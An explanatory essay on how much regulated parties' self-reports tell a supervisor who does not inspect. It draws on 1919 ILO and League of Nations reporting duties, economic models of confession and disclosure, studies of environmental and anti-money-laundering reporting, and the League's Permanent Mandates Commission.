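# How much regulated parties' own reports tell a supervisor who does not inspect

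## What self-reporting without inspection is, and when a report is informative

Self-reporting is a method of supervision in which the supervised party supplies the information about itself. For example, a factory manager sends an agency a yearly figure for the chemicals the plant released, or a government sends an international committee an account of its labour laws. A self-report here is a statement that a regulated party makes about its own conduct or condition to a supervisory body, meaning a public or international body that receives the reports and may question, criticise or penalise the reporter. Social scientists use the term more broadly. *Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) applies it to any data that rest on someone's description rather than the researcher's own observation. The paper notes that most people think of survey answers when they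 hear the term, though the term also covers the official returns of organisations.

In the pure form of self-reporting without inspection, a regulated party has a duty to report and knows far more about the matter than the supervisor, who reads the reports but does not inspect. Many regimes come close to this. *The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons 2020) describes self-reporting requirements as the most common form of "enforcement" in international law (quotation marks in the original). In one count it cites, about 85 of 227 arms control agreements provide for nothing more intrusive than self-reporting. National regulators also rely on self-reporting, often because they have no other affordable way to get the information they need.

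Governments have recently begun to impose the same kind of duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (the laws set the threshold by the computing power used in training). These companies must report on, among other things, internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including before public release. Outsiders have few other ways to learn about it.

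### Two reporting duties of 1919

Before the First World War there were only hints of such a system. Creamer and Simmons mention a draft labour convention of 1905 that called on national authorities to publish and exchange regular reports on how they were carrying it out. The modern form dates from the peace settlement of 1919, which contained two separate duties to report every year.

Members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which was set up to raise labour standards across countries, had a duty to report on their own compliance. The Peace Conference adopted the ILO's constitution in April 1919, and it became Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles. Under Article 408, as printed in the U.S. State Department's *Chapter II.—Procedure (Art. 400 to 420)*, each member agreed to report annually on "the measures which it has taken" to give effect to the labour conventions it had joined.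 The ILO's Governing Body could decide the form of the report and the particulars it had to contain. The Director then presented a summary to the next yearly Conference.

As worded, the duty covered measures, so a government could meet it by describing its statutes, without reporting conditions in its factories. It also covered only conventions that the government had ratified. By December 1945 the ILO had registered 25 ratifications of its 1919 convention on working hours in industry, and members that had not ratified it did not have to report annually on the subject.

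Checking came under different articles. An association of workers or employers could complain that a government was failing to observe a convention, and the Governing Body could publish the complaint and the government's answer together if it found the answer unsatisfactory. A complaint from another member state could lead to a Commission of Enquiry, and all members had to give the Commission any relevant information they held. These procedures began only when somebody complained or the Governing Body acted of its own accord, not automatically when a government submitted its annual report.

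For several years nobody had the specific job of examining the reports either. Chaib (2017), in *Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations*, recounts that the reports went straight to the Conference from 1919 to 1926. In 1926 the Conference created a committee of experts, which first met in 1927 with eight members. The committee was to identify cases where a government's information was incomplete or inadequate for a proper understanding of its position, note where states read a convention differently, and write technical reports, but it had no power to judge. The ILO did not decide until 1944 that its supervisors should look past the text of national laws to their application in practice. Soon afterwards it asked governments to send in information from their own labour inspectors.

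The other duty of 1919 fell on the powers that took over the former German and Ottoman territories as "mandates" of the League of Nations. Article 22 of the Covenant, in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, required an annual report on each territory and provided for a permanent commission to "receive and examine the annual reports" and advise the League's Council. The article does not mention visits, and the League's supervision of mandates became the first long trial of a body that could question the reporting powers without seeing the territories.

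### Inspection, audit and other neighbours

An inspection is the supervisory body's own examination of sites, records or systems, independent of what the reporter chooses to send. Treaty practice has long distinguished inspection from self-reporting. *A comparison of self-evaluating state reporting systems* (1995), a survey in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, defines self-evaluation as a state's monitoring of its own execution of an agreement, and it lists receiving such reports and supporting independent inspection as separate tasks of a supervisory organisation. Some regimes use both. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and then their yearly progress in destroying them, and the treaty's own organisation verifies the declarations on site. A state making such a declaration expects it to be checked soon, whereas a state that reports without inspection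 expects it only to be read.

An audit is an examination by an outside party other than the supervisor, often paid for by the party examined. The auditor examines the party directly, but the supervisor still gets a second-hand account.

Reports also differ in what triggers them. A periodic report is due at fixed intervals whether or not anything has happened, so the supervisor can tell when one is missing. An incident report is due only when a defined event occurs, so its absence is ambiguous. No such event may have occurred, or someone may have decided that an event fell just short of the definition.

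Under voluntary disclosure, a firm has no duty to report. The United States Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, "encourages self-reports of possible violations" and has closed many of the resulting cases without sanctions, as Creamer and Simmons note. Because firms may choose not to report, a supervisor has to interpret their silence. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman whose customers expect any product information he withholds to be unfavourable. This strong inference depends on the customers knowing that he has the information, a condition that often fails outside the model. A regulator who cannot tell whether a firm has run a test learns much less from the firm's silence about the result.

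A shadow report is a rival account of the conditions described in a regulated party's report, sent to the supervisory body by an outside group. The practice at the United Nations dates from 1962, when the Economic and Social Council invited non-governmental organisations with consultative status to submit their views alongside governments' human rights reports. The ILO now receives comments from trade unions and employers' associations together with each government's report. Ma (2025), in a study of the ILO, argues that information from such third parties lets an international organisation verify a state's claim of compliance. With a shadow report, the supervisory body no longer depends on the regulated party's account alone, although it still has not inspected the conditions itself.

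### From the condition to the reader

A supervisor's belief about a real condition depends on several steps. Someone measures the condition and someone records the measurement. Others select what goes into the report, word it, sign it and send it, and someone at the supervisor's end reads it. Long and colleagues use "misreporting" for every inaccuracy in self-reported data, whether it comes from fraud, typing errors or poor instruments. It is more useful for a supervisor to distinguish inaccuracies by the step that produced them, because each step fails in its own way and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

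At the measuring step, reports go wrong because the reporting party does not know the facts. Counts of COVID-19 deaths depended on doctors knowing which tests to use and how to distinguish deaths caused by the virus from deaths with another underlying cause. Long and colleagues observe that the counts may be less accurate where medical expertise or money for detection is short. A health ministry in such a place can report a low figure in good faith, just as a company that has never looked for a defect can report none.

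Bad record-keeping can spoil a good measurement. Long and colleagues searched for studies of how valid American prison population figures are and found none, even though prisons have a practical need for accurate counts. Staff count the inmates several times a day for security reasons, and a central state agency compares the counts with the number assigned to each institution. Most readers of self-reported data must likewise decide whether to trust a record-keeping system that no outsider has tested.

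Rappoport, writing on communication in criminal trials, financial audits and investment pitches, observes that when the audience can verify statements, selective presentation of evidence is a greater danger than misrepresentation. Omissions are hard to detect from a report alone because every statement in it may be true. For example, a chemical firm could truthfully describe nine tanks in good repair and leave out the tenth.

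A reporter who would rather not lie can be vague instead, writing that "appropriate measures are in place" or that "no material concerns remain". Such phrases fit a wide range of actual conditions. Chaib explains that an ILO expert who finds a report unclear can propose a direct request to the government for further information, and that the committee leaves these requests out of its published annual report. The government's answer may be clearer, but it is also a self-report.

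A responsible person signs the report when sending it, and may knowingly sign a false statement. Penalties for lying matter most at this step, and national regimes usually have some, while most international ones can threaten very little punishment. The reporter may also send nothing. In 1947 the UN General Assembly recommended that member states report each year on their steps to carry out its recommendations, including those on human rights. So few did that the Economic and Social Council dropped the system five years later.

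A report that avoids all of these problems can still fail because nobody reads it. In 1965 the Council began a new three-year cycle of human rights reports and sent them through a sub-commission on discrimination and minorities. According to Creamer and Simmons, the sub-commission generally failed to read them. John Humphrey, who reviewed the episode for the International Law Association, called this "a political victory" for the governments that opposed international enforcement. He still thought reporting might be the most practical means available, given how little oversight governments would accept.

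An error at an early step in this chain carries through to the report, even if everyone at the later steps is honest. A scrupulous company secretary who signs a return will pass on whatever the broken gauge showed. The chain also shows where the alternatives to self-reporting act. An inspector can go back to the start and take a fresh measurement. An auditor often starts from the client's records, and so inherits any earlier errors. The writer of a shadow report runs a second chain from the same condition, with its own gaps and slant, and the two accounts are useful to the supervisor mainly where they disagree.

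### Accurate, complete, informative

A report is accurate if what it states is true, complete if it states everything it was required to cover, and informative if it should change a careful reader's estimate of the real condition. These properties are easy to confuse, but a report can be accurate and complete without being informative.

The American rule on conflict minerals is the standard example of truth without much information. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies to disclose each year whether certain minerals in their products came from mines under the control of armed groups in the Congo. In the early reports, Creamer and Simmons write, companies typically claimed that they could not determine who controlled the mines. Most of them may well have been telling the truth. But if a company with clean suppliers and a company with dreadful ones both send in that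 same sentence, a reader who wants to tell them apart has gained nothing from it. (The duty had other effects. Some companies began to trace their supplies because they had to report on them, so a reporting rule may do some good while its reports remain poor reading.)

Completeness does not make a report informative either, because a report is complete once it contains what the law required. In the 1920s, a government that listed every labour statute it had passed under its conventions complied fully with Article 408, but the list did not show whether factory owners obeyed those statutes.

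An inaccurate report can still be informative. If a plant's manager always reports half of the true emissions, the reported figure doubles whenever the emissions do, and a reader who knows of the habit can recover the true amounts by multiplying by two. Misreporting does the most damage when the share left out rises with the true emissions, so that the plant with the worst year reports the same figure as the plant with the best.

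A supervisor may also be able to detect made-up numbers from their leading digits. Long and colleagues propose testing self-reported data against Benford's law, which describes how often each leading digit appears in many large collections of figures. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for the digit 1 and under 5% for the digit 9. People who invent figures tend to spread the digits more evenly. But if a set of numbers follows Benford's law, the same set divided by two also follows it, so the test would not catch the manager in the example above who halves every figure.

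### The likelihood ratio

What makes a report informative, then, is whether the reader would have been likely to receive a different one had the condition been different. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times likelier a given report is if conditions are bad than if they are good:

likelihood ratio = P(report | bad conditions) ÷ P(report | good conditions)

A report with a ratio of 1 gives no evidence about conditions, whether or not it is true. A ratio above 1 should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that conditions are bad, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. The odds of bad conditions after reading the report equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the ratio.

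This example uses invented numbers to show the mechanism. A supervisor oversees 1,000 firms and believes that 20% of them are unsound, meaning that they have a serious problem that cannot be seen from outside. A firm files a clean report if it admits no serious problem, and an adverse report if it admits one. Sound firms file a clean report 95% of the time; in the other 5% of cases, an anxious manager reports a problem that turns out not to be serious. Unsound firms file a clean report 70% of the time, some because they are hiding the problem and others because they have not found it.

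| | Clean report | Adverse report | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound firms | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unsound firms | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| All firms | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share unsound | about 16% | 60% | 20% |

Before any report comes in, a firm has a 20% chance of being unsound, or odds of 1 to 4. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers that chance only to about 16%. An adverse report has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6, which raises it to 60%. An adverse report from an interested party is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean one, but it is also scarce. A supervisor who follows up every adverse report will reach 60 of the 200 unsound firms and miss the other 140, which are among the 900 firms that filed clean reports.

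How much a supervisor can learn from a clean report depends heavily on the 70% figure for unsound firms. If only 20% of unsound firms managed to file a clean report, receiving one would lower the chance of a serious problem to 5%. If 95% did, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the supervisor would learn nothing from a clean report. The supervisor cannot determine the actual rate from the reports alone. Somebody must have independently established which firms were unsound, so regimes in which someone later checked the reports provide much better evidence than regimes in which nobody did.

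### Why four clean reports may be worth no more than one

Periodic reports can add up to stronger evidence, even if each one is weak. Suppose the firm files a clean report every year for four years. If each report were independent of the others, the supervisor could multiply the odds of a serious problem by 0.74 each time, and the probability would fall from 20% to 16%, 12%, 9% and finally about 7%.

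Independence here means that, among the unsound firms, those that filed a clean report last year are no more likely than the others to file one this year. That is unlikely to hold for a firm with something to hide. The manager who left the tenth tank out of the first report has at least one strong reason to leave it out of the second, since adding it would raise a question about the year before. Honest errors also repeat, because a firm that measures with the same faulty gauge will get the same faulty reading. In the extreme case, the same 70% of unsound firms file a clean report every year. If the sound firms are just as consistent, the second, third and fourth reports add nothing and the chance stays at about 16%.

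The chance that a firm is unsound can even rise slightly as clean reports accumulate. Suppose a random 5% of sound firms raise a false alarm each year. Only about 81% of sound firms then get through four years without one, while the 70% of unsound firms that always conceal their problems still have a clean record. A firm with four clean reports therefore has roughly an 18% chance of being unsound, slightly higher than after the first report alone.

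Most regimes probably lie between these cases. Suppose that false alarms are still random, and that half of the unsound firms conceal their problem every year while the other half report it in six years out of ten. In any one year, 70% of unsound firms' reports are still clean. After four years, fewer than 3% of the firms that sometimes report their problem still have an unbroken clean record. But the chance that a firm with four clean reports is unsound has fallen only to about 14%, because nearly all the unsound firms left in that group conceal their problem every year, and a fifth report will not expose them.

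## When a regulated party has reason to report truthfully

Economists who study law enforcement treat a firm's decision to admit a serious violation as a choice between a known penalty now and the risk of a much larger one if the firm conceals the violation and somebody finds out.

### The price of an admission

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave this choice its standard form. Let *r* be the cost to a party of admitting a violation, *p* the chance that the violation comes to light if the party keeps quiet, and *F* the penalty in that case. The party admits the violation if and only if

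r ≤ p × F

If a concealed violation carries a $1,000,000 penalty and the chance of discovery is 2%, concealment costs the firm $20,000 on average, so the firm will confess only if confessing costs no more than that. At a 20% chance, it will pay up to $200,000 to confess. When discovery is unlikely, the regulator therefore has to offer a very large discount for confessing, which at 2% is at least $980,000.

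In Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the regulator sets *r*, the fine for a confessed violation, equal to *pF*, the chance of examination times the fine for an unreported violation. Firms then commit the same violations as they would under random examinations without reporting, because the expected fine is the same. The regulator saves the money it would have spent examining the violators who confess. It still examines a share of the firms that reported nothing wrong, all of which are innocent in the model. These examinations have to continue because the threat of one is why guilty firms confess. If *p* fell to zero, a firm would confess only if confessing carried no fine.

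The result assumes that the firm knows what it has done and compares the two costs without risk aversion or moral scruple. It also assumes that an examination always uncovers the truth, and that a firm that confesses pays *r* and faces no further penalty.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. A firm that dislikes risk will pay somewhat more than *pF* to avoid the threat. If examiners miss some violations, the threshold falls in proportion. With a 20% chance of examination and one violation in four missed, the firm in the example will pay at most $150,000.

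Processing costs can cancel the scheme's advantage. Say an examination costs $5,000 and collecting a payment costs $200. At a 2% chance of examination, each confession saves the regulator an average of $100 in examinations but adds $196 in collection costs. Malik (1993) built a more elaborate model in which pollution is partly random, measurements are noisy, and both audits and punishments cost money. According to Heyes's survey, *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (2000), Malik found that a regulator who requires self-reports can audit firms less often but has to punish them more often, so the net effect can be a gain or a loss.

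Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why parties often fail to report truthfully. The discount may be too small, which they think is common in practice. The party may underestimate the risk or not know that it has done anything wrong, as when a firm does not realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Some parties also know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. This last explanation is a problem for a supervisor, who can at best estimate an average *p*. A discount that suits the average violator will draw confessions mainly from firms that expected to get caught anyway, while the firms least likely to be detected will not report.

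Some firms seem to report honestly as a matter of routine, without calculating whether it pays. Heyes notes that statistical models of how reporting responds to enforcement typically predict some reporting even when every enforcement variable is set to zero. These firms may be honest because of the character of their top managers, or because their employees and clients would not tolerate anything else. A supervisor without inspectors depends heavily on such firms, though their clean reports look the same as those of other firms.

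### Discovery without inspectors

When the supervisor does not inspect, *p* depends on other people and on luck. A victim may complain, an employee may talk, a competitor may become suspicious of a rival's low costs, or the hidden defect may cause a conspicuous accident. If each of these four routes had an independent 1% chance of exposing a violation, *p* would be just under 4%, and the firm in the example would pay at most about $39,000 to confess.

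The chance varies greatly with the kind of violation. A missing safety test, unlike an oil spill on a beach, has no victims or witnesses. Firms can also lower *p*. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have found ways to make their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine.

A worse condition is more likely to cause an accident or produce a victim, which raises *p*. It usually also raises *r*, the harm that comes from admitting it. Besides the official fine, *r* includes repairs, lawsuits from people who learn of the admission, and the closer scrutiny the supervisor may give the firm afterward. For the manager who signs the report, it may also include the loss of a career. A regulator who waives the fine reduces *r* but may still leave it far above *pF*.

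*F* can also be much smaller than the penalty in the statute. Heyes cites figures from Harrington (1988) for Connecticut, where the authorities knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. Those penalties averaged $221, or less than $6 per known violation. Under the simple formula, even a firm certain of being discovered would pay no more than that to confess.

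Yet firms in such regimes complied with pollution rules most of the time. Harrington explains this by proposing that a regulator can sort firms by their record. A firm with a good record escapes punishment when caught but moves into a group that faces the maximum penalty for its next violation. Firms in that group comply partly to avoid the penalty and partly to return to the first group. The prospect of harsher treatment can therefore deter violations even if the regulator rarely collects a fine, but someone still has to discover the violations.

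### Why a higher fine can mean fewer admissions

Raising every fine in the statute may not make reports more honest, because a higher fine for an admitted violation also raises *r*. In *Truth or consequences*, Livernois and McKenna (1999) modelled a regime with separate fines for breaking the pollution standard and for failing to report the breach. They found that under plausible conditions lower fines for the breach lead more firms to comply, and that a regulator can hold pollution to a given level at the lowest cost by setting that fine at zero.

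In Heyes's explanation, each firm has a pollution-control machine that may come unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports this must pay to plug the machine back in, while a firm that hides it may leave the machine off. The regulator gains more from the repair than from the fine.

A fine for the fault itself can discourage reporting, as an invented example shows. Suppose the repair costs $20,000, the chance of discovery is 10%, and a firm caught hiding the fault must make the repair and pay a $500,000 penalty for hiding it. If the fault itself carries no fine, reporting costs $20,000 and hiding costs $52,000 on average, so the firm reports. Now add a $50,000 fine for the fault, payable whether the firm confesses or gets caught. Reporting then costs $70,000 and hiding costs $57,000 on average, so the firm hides the fault and leaves its machine off.

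This is a reason to set the penalty for an admitted violation far below the penalty for a concealed one, which has to stay high. The argument also depends on the violator repairing the harm. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a confessing violator pays *r* and nothing else, so setting *r* at zero would let anyone commit a profitable violation, report it and keep the proceeds. Forgiving admitted violations makes most sense where they are usually accidental and admitting them leads to repair.

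### Reading the worst into silence

Readers may get the truth without punishing anyone. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom, in his paper on the salesman, showed how customers' suspicion of omissions can by itself force a seller to disclose.

Suppose that every firm has a safety score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with equal numbers of firms at each score, and that each firm may either prove its score or say nothing. If they all said nothing, a reader would assume that each firm had the average score, 3. Firms with a 4 or 5 would look better if they proved their scores, so they do. The silent firms now have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the 3s prove theirs too. The remaining 1s and 2s average 1.5, so the 2s also come forward. Only the 1s stay silent, and readers can infer their score from their silence.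 Economists call this process unravelling.

In this example, a firm can withhold its score but cannot misstate it. If that held in practice, supervisors would hardly need to compel reports. An independent laboratory certificate comes close, but a firm's own report to a supervisor who never visits does not, because a firm with a score of 1 can report a 5. Once the worst firms can do that, the best firms gain little by reporting truthfully, and liars are again restrained by the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty.

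*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) covers the case where the reader is unsure whether the firm has the information. Suppose that only half of the firms in the example have measured their score, and that a firm cannot prove it has not. A silent firm may then be ignorant of its score, in which case its expected score is the average of 3, or it may know that it has a 1 or a 2 and be hiding it. A reader who understands this will estimate a silent firm's score at about 2.6. That is better than a 1 or a 2, so the hiding firms have no reason to disclose. If the reader knew that 90% of firms had measured, the estimate would fall to about 1.7, and the firms with a 2 would disclose. Firms with low scores therefore gain less from staying silent as measuring becomes more common. A law that requires firms to run a test and keep the record can thus make silence more informative, even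 before anyone looks at a result.

Disclosure may also harm a firm, which may have to pay for the proof, reveal a trade secret, or give evidence to people who want to sue it. If the harm outweighs a gain of one point on the scale, a firm with a 2 would rather be taken for a 1 than prove it is a 2. Unravelling then stops before it reaches the bottom, and the reader cannot tell the mediocre firms from the very bad ones.

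In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the role of the reader's judgement in an experiment. Participants played a simple game in which a sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were correct. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough about information that a sender had withheld.

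The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. An official who reads real reports has more experience than a player in an experiment, and more at stake, but experience corrects a reader only if the truth eventually comes out. A supervisor who does not inspect may read reports for twenty years without learning what the silent firms left out. Such a supervisor therefore needs a deliberate rule for treating gaps as bad news.

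### Statements that nobody can check

Much of a typical self-report consists of claims that the reader cannot verify and that the writer loses nothing by making. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still inform the reader if the writer and the reader want nearly the same thing.

Suppose a plant's true condition is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and its manager wants the supervisor's estimate to be 10 points above the truth. An exact figure is then worthless, because the supervisor will expect padding and the manager will pad further to make up for that. But the manager can still report truthfully if the only choices are "below 30" and "above 30", which lead the supervisor to estimate 15 and 65 respectively. A manager whose plant scores exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25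 points from both, and so has no preference between the two statements. Managers with lower scores prefer the first and managers with higher scores prefer the second, so all of them tell the truth. No finer division of the scale works with this much bias, and if the manager wants an estimate 25 or more points too high, no report can inform the supervisor.

A vague report may therefore be the most precise one that a slightly biased writer can credibly give, rather than an evasion. But a firm that wants to look as clean as possible, whatever its condition, is far too biased to be credible even in vague terms. If nobody can check its claim that it has "no material concerns", the worst firm will say so as readily as the best, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Uncheckable statements deserve more weight when the writer needs the reader to understand the problem, as when a plant asks the authorities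 for help with a hazard it cannot manage alone.

### Too many reports

A penalty for failing to report can also produce too many reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, studied the reports that American banks must file when a customer's transaction looks suspicious. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transfer that the government later prosecutes as money laundering, but it pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Banks are reporting on other people, so they have less to hide than a firm reporting on itself. But they are never certain which transfers are criminal, and they cannot fit everything they know about a customer on a short form.

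Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering, and its staff classify 90% of each kind correctly. If the bank reports only the transfers that look suspicious, it files 1,080 reports, of which 90, or one in 12, concern laundering. The other 8,920 transfers look innocent, but 10 of them, or about 0.11%, are laundering.

Suppose each report costs the bank $50 and the government uncovers 10% of the laundering that banks do not report. When the fine rises above about $446,000, the bank saves money by reporting even the transfers that look innocent. It then files 10,000 reports, of which one in 100 concerns real laundering. That is the same proportion as among all transfers, so the reports no longer help an investigator decide where to look. If the government doubles its efforts and uncovers 20% of unreported laundering, the fine that triggers this behaviour drops to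 about $223,000. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, which already makes failing to report riskier for the bank.

American data loosely fit this account. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The Treasury's financial crimes unit imposed $0.1 million in fines for failure to file in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Officials complained of "defensive filing", in which banks submitted reports regardless of how suspicious they found the conduct.

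These national totals cannot show, however, that the extra reports caused the fall in prosecutions. Much else changed after the attacks of September 2001, including what prosecutors spent their time on. Takáts also takes the volume of laundering to have been stable, but estimates of it are rough.

Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks have some reason to leave out the trivial ones. Over-reporting can also arise in self-reports, wherever a rule penalizes omissions but not padding. A company that lists forty harmless deviations and one dangerous one has complied with its duty, but the supervisor may still miss the dangerous one.

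### What checking does to the reports

More inspection (a higher *p*) can reduce a firm's emissions without changing its report, Macho-Stadler (2006) found in *Environmental Regulation*, because the firm chooses both together. With no chance of an audit, the firm in her model pollutes as much as it likes and reports that it has met the standard exactly. As audits become more frequent, it first cuts its emissions and still claims full compliance. Its report begins to change only when audits are frequent.

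The following table applies her model to invented numbers. The legal limit is 20 tonnes. Each additional tonne of pollution is worth less to the firm than the one before, and tonnes beyond the 100th are worth nothing. The firm pays $40 for each tonne it admits to emitting above the limit. If an audit finds hidden emissions, the penalty is $80 for the first hidden tonne and rises with each further tonne.

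| Chance of an audit | Actual emissions (tonnes) | Reported emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20 |
| 10% | 80 | 20 |
| 25% | 60 | 20 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 |

As the chance of an audit rises from zero to 25%, the firm cuts its pollution by 40 tonnes but keeps reporting 20. As the chance rises from 25% to 50%, the firm's emissions don't change, but its report rises to match them. Someone who saw only the reports would think the firm had been clean and suddenly became dirty when audits became common.

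Field studies have to separate these two effects. Laplante and Rilstone (1996) studied Canadian pulp and paper mills in the late 1980s and found, as Shimshack and Ward (2002) recount, that both inspections and the mere threat of inspections reduced the mills' discharges. The effect of the threat is more interesting for a supervisor with few inspectors, since a mill that expects a visit may behave better before anyone arrives. But lower discharges do not establish that reports are more honest, since the firm in the example above cleaned up considerably and went on lying. And where a study takes its discharge figures from the mills' own returns, the two effects work against each other, because cleaner operation lowers the reported figures while greater honesty raises them.

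Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that on-site inspections led Italian banks to file more suspicious-transaction reports, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of intervention. They combined inspection records with data on the number and quality of the reports each bank filed before and after, and compared the change at inspected banks with the change over the same period at the others (a difference-in-differences design).

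The increase was not confined to low-quality reports, so stricter supervision does not necessarily produce the excess of such reports that Takáts feared. An inspector can look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas a fine for missed cases only encourages the bank to report more. The study's design is weaker where authorities choose which banks to inspect, because they may pick banks whose reporting was about to change anyway. The study also concerns reports on customers, which do a bank much less harm than confessing its own wrongdoing.

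The American evidence on voluntary confessions is discouraging. The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy lowers the punitive fines of firms that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. The agency has cited the record of disclosures as proof of the policy's success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations disclosed under the policy with those detected by ordinary enforcement, and found that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. They examined every case in the policy's docket from 1994 to 1999, and more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, according to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*.

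A firm with nothing worse to report would produce the same record, and the violations that regulators detect are not a representative sample of all violations either. But the pattern is what the condition *r* ≤ *pF* predicts if serious violations cost far more to admit, in repairs and lawsuits, than the waived fine is worth. Admitting to a late form costs a firm little, and the agency would easily notice it anyway. Buried waste is expensive to admit, and a firm that expects no inspector may prefer not to look for it at all.

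## Questioning without visiting: the League of Nations mandates

Between 1921 and 1939 the League of Nations tried to make up for being unable to inspect its mandates by having experts read reports on them and then question the officials responsible for the reports face to face. The mandates were fourteen former German and Ottoman territories that seven governments administered on the League's behalf instead of annexing them. The A mandates (Syria and Lebanon, Palestine with Transjordan, and Iraq) were supposedly close to independence. The six B mandates were in tropical Africa. The five C mandates were South West Africa and several groups of Pacific islands, which South Africa, Australia, New Zealand and Japan ran almost as parts of their own territory.

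The Permanent Mandates Commission examined the yearly reports of these governments, known as mandatory powers, under Article 22 of the Covenant. In August 1920 the League's Council accepted that a report should cover "the whole moral and material situation of the peoples under the mandate". A mandatory power therefore had to describe conditions as well as laws, which was more than the ILO asked of its members at the time.

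### From questionnaire to published minutes

*The Mandates System* (1945), an official study by P. M. Anker of the League's Mandates Section, describes how the Commission drew up questionnaires for the B and C mandates in 1921 and how most governments came to build their reports around them. One question was what measures, "generally speaking", the government had adopted for the welfare of the inhabitants, which a government could answer with a list of good intentions. In a new version in 1926, the Commission also asked roughly how much tax the government took from the inhabitants and how much it spent on their education and health. It also asked about particular practices, such as buying women under the guise of a dowry and pledging people as security for debt. Precise questions like these make it harder to give a truthful but uninformative answer.

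The Commission had nine members at first and later ten, most of them from countries without mandates. The Council chose them for their expertise, and they could not hold a post that made them directly dependent on their governments. They examined every report in the presence of a representative of the government that had sent it. At first the representative was usually an official from the home capital. In 1924 the Commission asked for the people who ran the territories, the Council agreed, and over the following years the High Commissioner for Palestine, the Governor of Tanganyika and others came to Geneva to answer questions.

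After the representative left, the members drafted observations for the Council. The representative could attach comments, and the Council usually sent the observations to the government and asked it to act on them. The Commission could not give orders. Its strongest sanction was publicity, since the League published the observations, the comments and the minutes, which eventually filled about 8,000 pages. The questioning took place in private. In June 1930, only part of the first of eighteen meetings was public, according to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Eighteenth Session* (1930).

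### What the questioning brought out

The Commission was good at comparing one part of a report with another. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) has several examples. Nauru's inhabitants each owed a yearly tax of 15 shillings, but the island's budget showed no receipts from it. The people of Tanganyika were almost all farmers, so the Commission asked why the statistics showed large imports of maize and rice from India. In the French Cameroons, a customs ordinance seemed to favour French goods. The French representative said the authorities gave no such preference in practice, and the Commission asked for a clearer text.

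Questions worked best when a member had information from another source. In 1930 Valentine Dannevig, the Norwegian member, had heard that quite a few Arab girls in Palestine married before the age of 14. The British representative replied that Palestine had no problem like India's, and that he could not say what the minimum ages were. Dannevig raised the matter again in 1932, citing concern among several women's and children's associations. The new High Commissioner, Sir Arthur Wauchope, told her that he had begun looking into it after learning of her earlier question. By 1934 the minimum age for girls was 14.

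Answers that a government's representative gave the Commission in person were still self-reports. In 1923 the Belgian representative stated that his government had completely abolished slavery in Ruanda-Urundi, and the Commission declared itself "highly gratified". The Belgian report under review, for 1922, mentioned a fairly serious rising that troops had put down that year. The representative's explanation reassured the members, who asked only for more detail if there was another rising. They had no means of testing his explanation or his statement about slavery.

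The material was also often old. The report on Western Samoa that the Commission examined in August 1923 covered the year to March 1922. New Zealand had already issued the next one, but it arrived too late for the session.

### Petitions, hearings and visits

Under rules of January 1923, the inhabitants of a mandate could petition the League only through the mandatory power, which could add its own comments. The Commission did not accept anonymous petitions, so inhabitants who wanted to accuse the government had to give the government their names. Petitions from outside the territory went straight to the Commission's chairman, who rejected the trivial ones and sent the rest to the government for its observations. Organisations abroad therefore had an easier route than the people they wrote about. In November 1929, for instance, the Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society in London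 petitioned about the treatment of Bushmen in the Gobabis district of South West Africa. South Africa replied in writing in January, and the Commission's members questioned its representatives that June.

The Commission did not visit the territories or give petitioners an official hearing, though individual members could meet them privately. A petition from the Palestine Arab Congress led the Commission to discuss visits in 1925, when the Spanish member found the official explanations inadequate and proposed going to Palestine. The Italian chairman saw no objection in principle. The British member called the idea "quite impracticable", arguing that a mandatory power would be put in the position of a defendant and lose prestige. The Dutch vice-chairman thought a right of enquiry would be a step forward in theory, but doubted that any power would submit to one.

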